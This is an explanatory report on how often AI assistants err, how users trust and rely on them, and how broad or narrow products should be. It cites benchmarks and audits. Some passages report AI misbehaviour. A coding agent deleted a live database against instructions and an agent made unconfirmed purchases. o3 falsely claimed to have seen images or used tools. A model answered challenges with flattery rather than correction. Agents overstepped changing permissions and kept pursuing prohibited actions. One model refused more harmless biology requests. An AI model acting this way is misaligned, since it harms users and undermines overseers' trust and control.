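# Product scope and user trust in unreliable language model assistants

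## Errors, trust and product scope: the basic terms

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to give useful replies. Companies that sell these assistants must decide how many kinds of request a product should accept, knowing that some answers will be wrong and that users will often not notice.

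Suppose someone asks an assistant for a bread recipe, then for the right dose of a painkiller for her child, then whether a shop has to refund a coat she has worn once. All three replies come in the same clear, friendly prose, but one is wrong, and she can't tell which from the wording. A flat loaf would do her little harm, but a wrong dose could put the child in hospital.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen chatbot answers to health questions in hypothetical scenarios. The researchers had labelled five of the answers inaccurate. Depending on the question, between 11% and 36% of participants took an inaccurate answer to be accurate, and more than a third accepted bad advice about a headache with disturbed vision. Participants did trust the inaccurate answers less, by about two points on a seven-point scale. They generally perceived the chatbot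 as confident, even when its phrasing was tentative.

### Why fluent answers can be false

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. It gets spelling and grammar right almost every time because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a private person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears once in the training text, or never, the model has nothing to generalise from. It has still seen many sentences about birthdays, so it can write a fluent one with a plausible date, and the fluency is little evidence that the date is correct.

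The mathematical version of the argument compares writing with sorting. Take a mixture of valid and false statements, half of each, and use the language model to sort them, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

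Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those in the training text. For birthdays the first correction is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

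Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). A guessed birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

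The term "hallucination rate" is defined in more than one way, and the same figures give different rates under different definitions. OpenAI uses it to mean wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 75% and 26% for the two models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis excludes the questions a model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of declining. On that definition, the two models would score about 99% and 33%. A model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate on the second definition if it nearly always guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

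Users could tolerate a fair number of errors if the assistant reliably told them how sure to be of its answers. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is useful but not sufficient. An assistant that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which answers to doubt. Confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, a property researchers call discrimination.

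Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, asked models to rate their confidence after finishing a task. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had improved on only one of two tests. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared how much confidence people think hedging words convey with the models' confidence in the answers that contained them, and found that the two did not match.

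### Wrong facts, unstable answers and wrong actions

The assistant can mishandle the question about the coat in several ways. It may get a fact wrong by misstating the shop's rule. It may tell one customer yes and another no when their cases are identical. If the shop has connected it to the payment system, it may also send a refund that the customer isn't owed.

Wrong facts are the most familiar kind of failure and in some ways the easiest to deal with, because a user can check them against a source. Instability, where a model gives different answers to the same question, is harder to see because most people ask only once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Such disagreement is a warning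 that the model doesn't know the answer, while agreement is weaker evidence that it does, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Rabanser and colleagues measured instability in agents, meaning models that use tools to take actions over several steps. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets, one of general research tasks and one of simulated customer service. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p̂ of its runs on a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p̂ − 1)². The score is designed to measure consistency separately from accuracy, so an agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36. Scores were low for every model, including those from 2026, and the team found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. Some of the variation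 comes from randomness in the software. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines two other sources, ambiguous instructions and agents that choose a different plan on each run.

Unlike a wrong answer, a wrong action can do damage before anyone has read anything. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In their customer-service tests, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, though the newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The same error rate can therefore be tolerable in one product and unacceptable in another. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful helper if a person reviews each output before it takes effect, but without review, the failures in the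 remaining 10% all take effect.

### Trust and reliance

How much harm an error does depends partly on what the user does with the answer, which is separate from what she thinks of the assistant. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on autopilots, factory controls and similar machinery, and defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treated reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Later studies usually measure trust by asking people, and much of what they record is the belief that the assistant will be right or act as wanted, which Lee and See place before trust. Reliance shows in whether people accept, check, change or ignore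 the output.

Trust and reliance often diverge. A user in a hurry may copy an answer she half doubts, and another may trust the assistant but still do the work herself because she enjoys it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the reasons other than trust that people rely on a system. So a survey showing that users trust a product less after an error does not establish that they have begun to check its answers.

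Lee and See were concerned with mismatches in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours because they failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Such failures are now called over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance then requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Lee and See put "appropriate reliance" in their subtitle but, as *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out, never defined it.

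Trust has high "functional specificity" when it varies with each of a system's abilities, and low specificity when a person forms one opinion of the whole system. If a user gets good recipes from an assistant for a month and then trusts it just as much on drug doses, their trust has low specificity. A general-purpose assistant makes this mistake easy because every answer arrives in the same window and the same voice. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that an assistant's breadth can create an illusion of universal competence.

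### When checking is worth the trouble

The definitions of over- and under-reliance depend on whether the answer turned out to be right, but a user has to decide whether to check it before she knows. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and c the loss from the time and effort spent checking. If she doesn't check, she loses pL on average, so checking is worthwhile when pL is greater than c.

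Suppose the coat cost $200, all of which she will lose if the assistant has misread the refund rule. Checking the shop's own terms would take a few minutes of her time, which she values at $4. If the assistant is wrong on 5% of such questions, her expected loss without checking is 5% of $200, or $10, so checking is worthwhile. But if she believes the assistant is wrong only 1% of the time, she will estimate the loss at $2 and skip the check. Her actual expected loss is still $10, so skipping the check leaves her $6 worse off per answer, on average.

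Nineteen times out of twenty, skipping the check saves her $4 and nothing bad happens, so her experience will mostly reinforce her mistake until a wrong answer costs her $200. Even then, she needs ground-truth feedback to recognize the error, which means learning from a source other than the assistant whether the answer was right. She will get that feedback when the shop refuses the refund, but with a recipe or a historical date she may never find out. If she does, the company may attempt what researchers call trust repair, with an apology, an explanation or a promise to do better.

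Her optimism about p would not be unusual. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language model answers, though it tested models that are now old. Overestimating p would also cost her money. If the true rate were 1% and she believed it was 5%, she would pay $4 each time to avoid an expected loss of $2.

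The calculation assumes that a check always finds the error in time to avoid the whole loss. A check that catches only half of all errors saves $5 on average, barely more than it costs, and one that catches fewer than 40% costs more than it saves. Questioning the assistant seems to be a particularly doubtful way to check. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals at the Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were wrong, and the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques instead of a correction.

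L also varies far more between requests than c does. With $5 of flour at stake, an error rate of 5% means an expected loss of 25 cents, so nobody should spend $4 checking a bread recipe. For the child's painkiller, the stakes are so high that almost any error rate justifies reading the leaflet. If a user skips checking the recipe and the loaf fails, a study that scores reliance answer by answer would count this as over-reliance because she accepted a wrong answer, although her decision was reasonable. Over-reliance can therefore also mean checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant.

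### Three product designs

Product scope is the range of requests a product accepts and the actions it may take. A company can offer a general-purpose assistant, which accepts requests on almost any subject, or a narrow product built for one field, task or set of sources. The narrow product rejects other requests or has no means of receiving them. A third option is a broad assistant that declines or asks a clarifying question when its answer is uncertain.

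Any of these may use retrieval, in which the software fetches documents, such as the shop's refund policy, for the model to use in its answer. Designers also need to decide separately which subjects an assistant can discuss and which actions it can take. A bot that can discuss only refunds may still have the authority to pay them out, while a general-purpose assistant without tools can discuss the same refund but cannot send the money.

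## How often current assistants are wrong

To decide whether an answer is worth checking, a user needs to estimate p, the probability that it is wrong. Published error rates vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5, gives two for gpt-5-main, the fast model that answered most ChatGPT questions at the time. Without web access, gpt-5-main gave wrong answers to 47% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA. With web access, it made a major factual error in 11.6% of its responses to requests typical of ordinary ChatGPT use. Both figures can be right because the two tests used different questions, tools and definitions of an error.

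Testers have measured assistants' errors on very hard questions, in ordinary conversations, on public matters such as voting, and in agent tasks. To judge how often an assistant will get her own requests wrong, a user has to work out which of these categories they most resemble.

### Hard questions answered from memory

Artificial Analysis built a test of what models do when a question is at or beyond the limit of their knowledge. The test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. The aim was to ask questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

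Each question has one short, exact answer. In one, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 counts as wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The models get no documents and no web search. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident and told that declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the answers.

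The test yields two main scores besides plain accuracy:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Suppose three models each face 1,000 questions, and none of their answers is partly correct.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
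|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 295 | 205 | 59% | 20.5 | 37% |
| B | 900 | 59 | 41 | 59% | 84.1 | 6% |
| C | 500 | 20 | 480 | 4% | 48 | 4% |

A and B have the same hallucination rate, but A is wrong in more than a third of its answers and B in about one in sixteen. The rate therefore cannot show how often a model's answers are wrong unless its accuracy is also known. It does show how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. A and B usually guess, and C almost always declines.

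Artificial Analysis reported the 59% rate in November 2026 for a real model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and either declined the rest or gave partly correct answers. The rate is therefore not the share of all its answers that were wrong, even on this very difficult test. In late October, the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 11% and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort.

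A model's hallucination rate can be much higher than the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, on the results page for the current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have been wrong on about 12% of questions. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (12 out of 21). It guesses wrongly on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but only about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong.

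Conversely, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate on the results page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The index has a similar weakness. A model that declined every question would score zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Hallucination rates also depend on a model's settings. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, compared with the 11% it had at high effort, so a listed rate may not hold for the product that a particular customer uses.

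Scores have risen quickly. The best index in the 2025 paper was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. The rise to 67 probably understates the progress, because Artificial Analysis's October 2026 revision of the test removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

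The test is most useful to a user for judging answers about obscure facts that the assistant doesn't look up. Even then, its scoring may not match the user's needs. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so answering raises a model's score on average whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold may suit someone settling a bet, but a parent asking about a painkiller would want the assistant to be much surer before it named a dose. The best model also varies by subject. In 2025, models from three companies led in the six broad fields, and the paper recommends choosing a model by its intended use.

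### Errors in ordinary conversations

Most requests are easier than these, and most assistants can now search the web. To estimate how often ChatGPT erred in everyday use, OpenAI ran its models, with browsing switched on, on prompts representative of real conversations. A grading model with web access then looked for factual errors in the responses. In August 2025, OpenAI reported these results:

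| Model | Responses with at least one major error | Factual claims with a major or minor error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.6% | 12.9% |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 11.6% | 9.6% |
| o3 | 22.0% | 12.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.8% | 4.5% |

These models are now several generations old, so the figures are best treated as historical. They still show how much error rates can change in one generation and how much they can differ between two models in the same product. In August 2025, a ChatGPT user might have received an answer from either gpt-5-main or gpt-5-thinking because the software selected the model automatically, and gpt-5-main was more than twice as likely to make a major error.

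The right-hand column counts responses with at least one major error, so the 11.6% for gpt-5-main leaves out responses with only minor errors. Its responses contained about six and a half factual claims on average. If errors fell on those claims independently, a 9.6% error rate per claim would put at least one error, major or minor, in nearly half of all responses. The real share would be lower if errors are concentrated in the same responses. Minor errors matter to someone copying figures into a report, though a reader who only wants the gist of a subject can probably ignore them.

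The accuracy of these numbers depends on the grading model. When OpenAI had people assess the same claims independently, they agreed with the model 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to catch genuine errors that the people had missed. Still, with disagreement on a quarter of the claims, a figure as small as 4.8% can't be exact. The comparison between models is more reliable because the same grader assessed them all.

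An assistant can also be wrong about its own work. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about them, it classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, because the model answered as though it had seen something. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 9%. When OpenAI deliberately broke the models' browsing tools, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. These tests were artificial, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in normal use. The behaviour matters to users because a false report that a search or calculation succeeded removes the usual reason to check it.

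Later tests don't always allow the same reading. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, includes a factuality test on conversations that users had flagged. Users tend to flag replies that seem wrong to them, so these conversations contain a far higher share of troublesome requests than normal traffic does. The test also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, which are the ones users are most likely to act on. A model that failed on 30% of flagged conversations might fail on 2% of all conversations, or on 10%. To convert one rate into the other, OpenAI would need to know how often users flag replies and how often unflagged replies are wrong.

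Flagged conversations can still help to compare models on difficult requests, though the comparison tends to favour the newer model. If an older model wrote the flagged replies, nearly all of them are failures because they were selected that way, and some are chance failures that the model wouldn't repeat on a second attempt. A new model that was no better overall would also get some of those requests right, so it would seem better than the older one.

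### Audits of public-interest questions

Developers choose the prompts and graders for their own tests, but outside organisations have also tested assistants on subjects where wrong answers could affect people's rights or votes. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They then graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and balance.

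Many of the answers were accurate, and none of the models repeated the central falsehoods surrounding the more sensitive topics. The recurring faults were narrower, such as giving an outdated policy or figure as current. Several chatbots also presented a rule as UK-wide when it differed between the four nations, so a user in Scotland might get the English rule with no warning. In a few cases a chatbot was plainly inconsistent over time, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Twenty-two questions are too few to supply a general error rate, but repeating them daily can expose an answer that is right one day and wrong the next, which a one-off test could miss.

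Voting rules change and vary by place, which also caused problems for the chatbots in Full Fact's test. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested assistants on these rules. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a large test that the nonprofit commissioned from a consultancy, Dewey Digital. The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as prompts, to match what voters really ask. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

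The products behind those averages differed widely. On the voting questions, about a third of Claude's answers were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Error rates also varied by subject. Across all the questions, which included candidates' policies, backgrounds and controversies as well as voting, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

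*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a smaller test with more detailed grading. In June, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models 15 questions for each of ten states. They turned web search on and compared the replies with answers they had compiled from official sources. In English, 6% of the replies were inaccurate, 6% outdated and 16% incomplete. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late.

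The error rate is 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on which of these faults one counts (the last figure reflects rounding). The team treats the 12% as potentially misleading and describes the incomplete answers as accurate but missing useful information. The definition in its grading guide is more severe: an incomplete answer is correct at its core but could still leave a voter with a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. By that standard, the 29% is closer to what a voter needs to know, since it matters little to her whether she lost her vote because of a false statement or an omission.

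A third audit found a higher error rate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI tested four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. The share rose to 90% when failures of balance and choice of sources were included. The three audits used different prompts and products, in different months, and graded the answers by different rules, so averaging their results would be a mistake, and the differences don't mean that the lowest or highest figure must be wrong.

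The first two studies do agree on some comparisons. OpenAI's product came out well ahead of Anthropic's in both, and de la Fuente and colleagues judged 89% of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, against 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they ran each prompt only once, and they chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where mistakes were more likely. They also tested every model except Meta's through its developer interface, which may lack election safeguards present in the consumer app. The gap between the two products therefore gives some guidance on which to consult about voting, but the scores are a poor estimate of how often either is wrong in general.

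Language made a difference for every model. The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish, mostly because the Spanish answers left out exceptions and details voters would need. In the test by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 32% of Spanish voting answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Spanish speakers who rely on published English figures would therefore expect better answers than they are likely to get.

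De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash performed about equally well but cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. A user can still open the links and read them, but their presence alone is little reason to trust an answer.

Assistants did much better at rejecting well-known falsehoods. When the team asked leading questions built around false or misleading claims, such as stories of rigged voting machines, no model endorsed the claim more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states and did better than traditional search results, although the AI summaries at the top of search pages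 did worse. Assistants probably do worse on voting logistics because a famous falsehood attracts many published corrections, while a county's new deadline may appear on one official page and the old deadline on dozens of others. A user who sees an assistant firmly correct a conspiracy theory may therefore trust it when it gives the wrong deadline.

The newest broadcasters' study of how assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published more than a year ago by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The main results, repeated in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), were that 45% of the responses had significant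 issues and 31% had sourcing problems. In its press release, the EBU (2025) argued that the problem was systemic and not tied to any one language, market or assistant.

The EBU published its 45% figure less than three months after OpenAI published its figures of 11.6% and 4.8%. The two organisations tested different requests and judged the answers by different standards. To a broadcaster, a response that misattributes a report or cites no source for it is a serious failure, even if every fact is correct. A reader who only wants to know who won an election might not mind. The EBU study is good evidence that news answers in 2025 often fell short of journalistic standards, but it can't establish how often today's assistants get the news wrong.

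### Agents on repeated tasks

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose an agent completes 90% of a shop's refund requests correctly. If it fails on every request involving gift cards and no others, staff can learn this and handle those requests themselves. If it instead has a 10% chance of failing on any request, nobody can predict which customer will get the wrong refund, and the agent is much harder to supervise.

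The consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use distinguishes the two. It averages (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a given task.

The first agent scores 1, because p̂ is either 1 or 0 for every task. The second has a true success rate of 0.9 on each task, which gives (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. A short test would overstate its score slightly. With five runs per task, it would get all five right 59% of the time and look perfectly consistent, so its measured score would average about 0.71.

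The team tested its 15 models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer, consults a database and changes bookings or issues refunds under fixed rules. The team used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. On any benchmark, a wrong answer key can make a correct agent look unreliable and its justified confidence look like overconfidence.

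Overall reliability, which combines consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well its confidence predicts success, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on the open-ended ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks make it easier to behave the same way each time, while open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail. They add that differences in difficulty or in the testing procedure could also explain the gap. The result suggests that products with a narrower scope may be more reliable, but the two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of scope. Comparisons of specialised medical and legal tools with general assistants address that effect more directly.

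Surprisingly, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one. Most agents coped well when the testers made tools fail or return errors, but many did worse when the testers merely reworded the instructions. Customers will phrase the same request in hundreds of ways, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan", so a company that tests its agent with only one phrasing may overestimate how reliable it is.

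The testing conditions were probably generous, because where a model allowed it, the team switched off the randomness with which models usually choose their words. An agent running with that randomness on might vary more. However, the newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and their successors may be more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency should be measured separately even as accuracy rises, because current agents are far from perfect and two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. They grant that an agent that never failed would also be perfectly consistent.

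### How errors accumulate

Most tests score one answer or one task at a time, but people use assistants repeatedly. OpenAI's 2025 figure for major errors by gpt-5-thinking is close to 5% of answers. At a 5% error rate, if errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 answers is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. At a 1% error rate, it is 18%. A user who asks ten questions a day at the 5% rate will receive about 15 wrong answers a month.

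Errors in real use are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a user asks 20 questions about one tax rule, and there is a 5% chance that the assistant has misunderstood the rule and will get every answer wrong. The average is one error in 20 answers, the same as if each answer had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, but she now has a 95% chance of getting no wrong answers and a 5% chance of getting 20. She may use the assistant for months without trouble and then have to redo a whole tax return. Asking more questions about the same rule would not protect her, because each answer would rest on the same misunderstanding.

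For agents, the chance of error accumulates within a single task. If a task needs 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success, an agent that can't recover from a failed step will complete the task only 36% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes will do better. Without such correction, an agent would need to succeed on about 99.5% of its steps to finish 90% of its 20-step tasks.

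## The view that one broad assistant is best

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each dot works on a separate cloud computer, where it can browse the web and use apps that the user links to it, from a choice of over 4,000, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing dots*, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything".

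An internal OpenAI strategy document from late 2024, summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Aims to Develop and Distribute 'Super-Assistant'*, set the goal of an assistant that could help with any task a capable person could do on a computer. Digital Trends' *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become a super app* reports that Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, has spoken of a "personal agent" that helps "across everything in your life". Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, made the case to companies as well as consumers, arguing in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* that businesses need a shared foundation for their agents "instead of deploying tons of point solutions", meaning separate products for separate tasks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly wrote in May 2025 that Google wanted to turn its Gemini app into a universal AI assistant.

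The case for breadth consists of five independent arguments about how well a broad product serves its users, and it doesn't require the assistant to be right every time. The companies make some of these arguments openly. They also have commercial reasons for selling one product, which would apply even if all five failed.

### One better model improves every use

*The Work Now Within Reach*, by OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar (2026), lists computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work as areas in which GPT-6 Astra leads. Using one model for all six makes business sense because the company can improve every use by replacing that model, instead of having to improve six separately trained systems. Someone who only wants help with letters also benefits from the company's work for programmers.

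The argument works if gains in one area carry over to the others, or at least don't make them worse. This is its weakest premise, because new models don't improve evenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol. In a replay of about 50,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol was flagged for serious misbehaviour 36% less often than its predecessor. But it scored lower on writing efficient code for AI chips and slightly lower on debugging research software. On biology questions, it handled the most dangerous requests more safely, but refused 3.6% of harmless ones, up from 1.1%.

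A biology student could find the assistant less useful after an update that OpenAI had good reason to consider an improvement. An update to a broad product spreads such losses as widely as its gains. Users who had learned which tasks the old model did well would have to learn this again for the new one, and the company may never have tested some of their uses.

### Users find uses that nobody planned

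The developer of a narrow product has to decide in advance what people will want from it, while the developer of a broad one can release it and see how people use it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 partly to get feedback, and it still releases products this way. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) recalls asking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, why only Pro subscribers could use dots at first. Altman said that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help both OpenAI and users learn how people use them. In *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet*, Sottiaux gave another reason for small releases, saying that AI changes too quickly for a company to risk "a big splash" that turns out to be a mistake.

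Ortiz's experience is an example of an unplanned use. She had been sceptical of agents and had rarely found one helpful. Then she switched on a dot without giving it any instructions, and it began sending her observations that amazed her. She didn't know she wanted such observations, so she could hardly have chosen a narrow product to provide them.

The argument holds only if people try new things and recognise which of them worked, and the company finds out. Recognition is the hardest of these to count on, because a person trying the assistant in an unfamiliar field is usually poorly placed to judge the answer. If a tenant asks about a dispute with her landlord and gets a fluent but wrong account of the law, she may conclude that she has discovered a new use for the assistant, and she will look to OpenAI like a satisfied customer.

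People also seem to explore less than the argument implies. Simo wrote that models can do far more than most people experience day to day, and The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar point. In September 2026, more than 35 million people a week used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or ChatGPT Work, its tool for long projects, which is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Cost and availability probably explain part of the gap, but nearly four years after ChatGPT's launch, most people were still not using its most capable tools. Dots may change this by proposing uses themselves, though OpenAI would then be relying on the agent's judgement of what is useful as well as the user's.

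### Real requests cross fields

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks ago. The dot finds that the price has dropped by $300, checks whether the shop matches lower prices, and starts a refund request once the user approves. This involves shopping, reading a contract and writing to customer service, and it requires access to an old receipt. A shopping tool might find the lower price and a legal tool might explain the policy, but the user would have to notice that she needed both.

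OpenAI has run into such boundaries in its own products. It once offered two separate tools, Operator, an agent that used websites, and Deep Research, which gathered and summarised information. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* explains that Operator couldn't analyse data and Deep Research couldn't interact with websites. OpenAI merged them into a single agent in July 2025. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients, which neither older tool could have handled well alone.

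The inconvenience of dividing work between assistants depends on how often requests involve more than one of them and how easily the user can carry the work across herself. Copying a price from one window to another takes seconds, but re-explaining a family's finances to a second assistant could take an hour. The argument for one broad assistant also assumes that it will keep each task's limits separate. This is the argument's weakest point, because a separate refund tool that never had the user's medical records can't misuse them.

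OpenAI tested this for dots. Each trial consisted of a first task, five or ten related tasks and a final task, all in the same working environment. What the dot was allowed to do often changed between tasks without the user saying so, and it had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. Dots overstepped their limits in 8.6% of trials with five related tasks and 19.7% of trials with ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks or editing a shared document, as moderate and found no severe ones.

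The rate should rise somewhat with a longer chain, since there are more chances to overstep. If every task carried the same independent risk, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply about 14% over twelve. The observed rate was 19.7%, so the risk per task may grow with chain length, although the difference could be due to chance. Setting an explicit amount of reasoning improved the results for longer chains.

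Dots did better when the limits were explicit, passing all 17 trials in which a permission changed openly during a task. But in 15% to 17% of runs in a separate test, GPT-6 Astra kept pursuing an action after a warning had prohibited it. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use. The results do suggest that an assistant can be good at every field a request touches and still make mistakes when moving between them.

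### Many errors are cheap to catch

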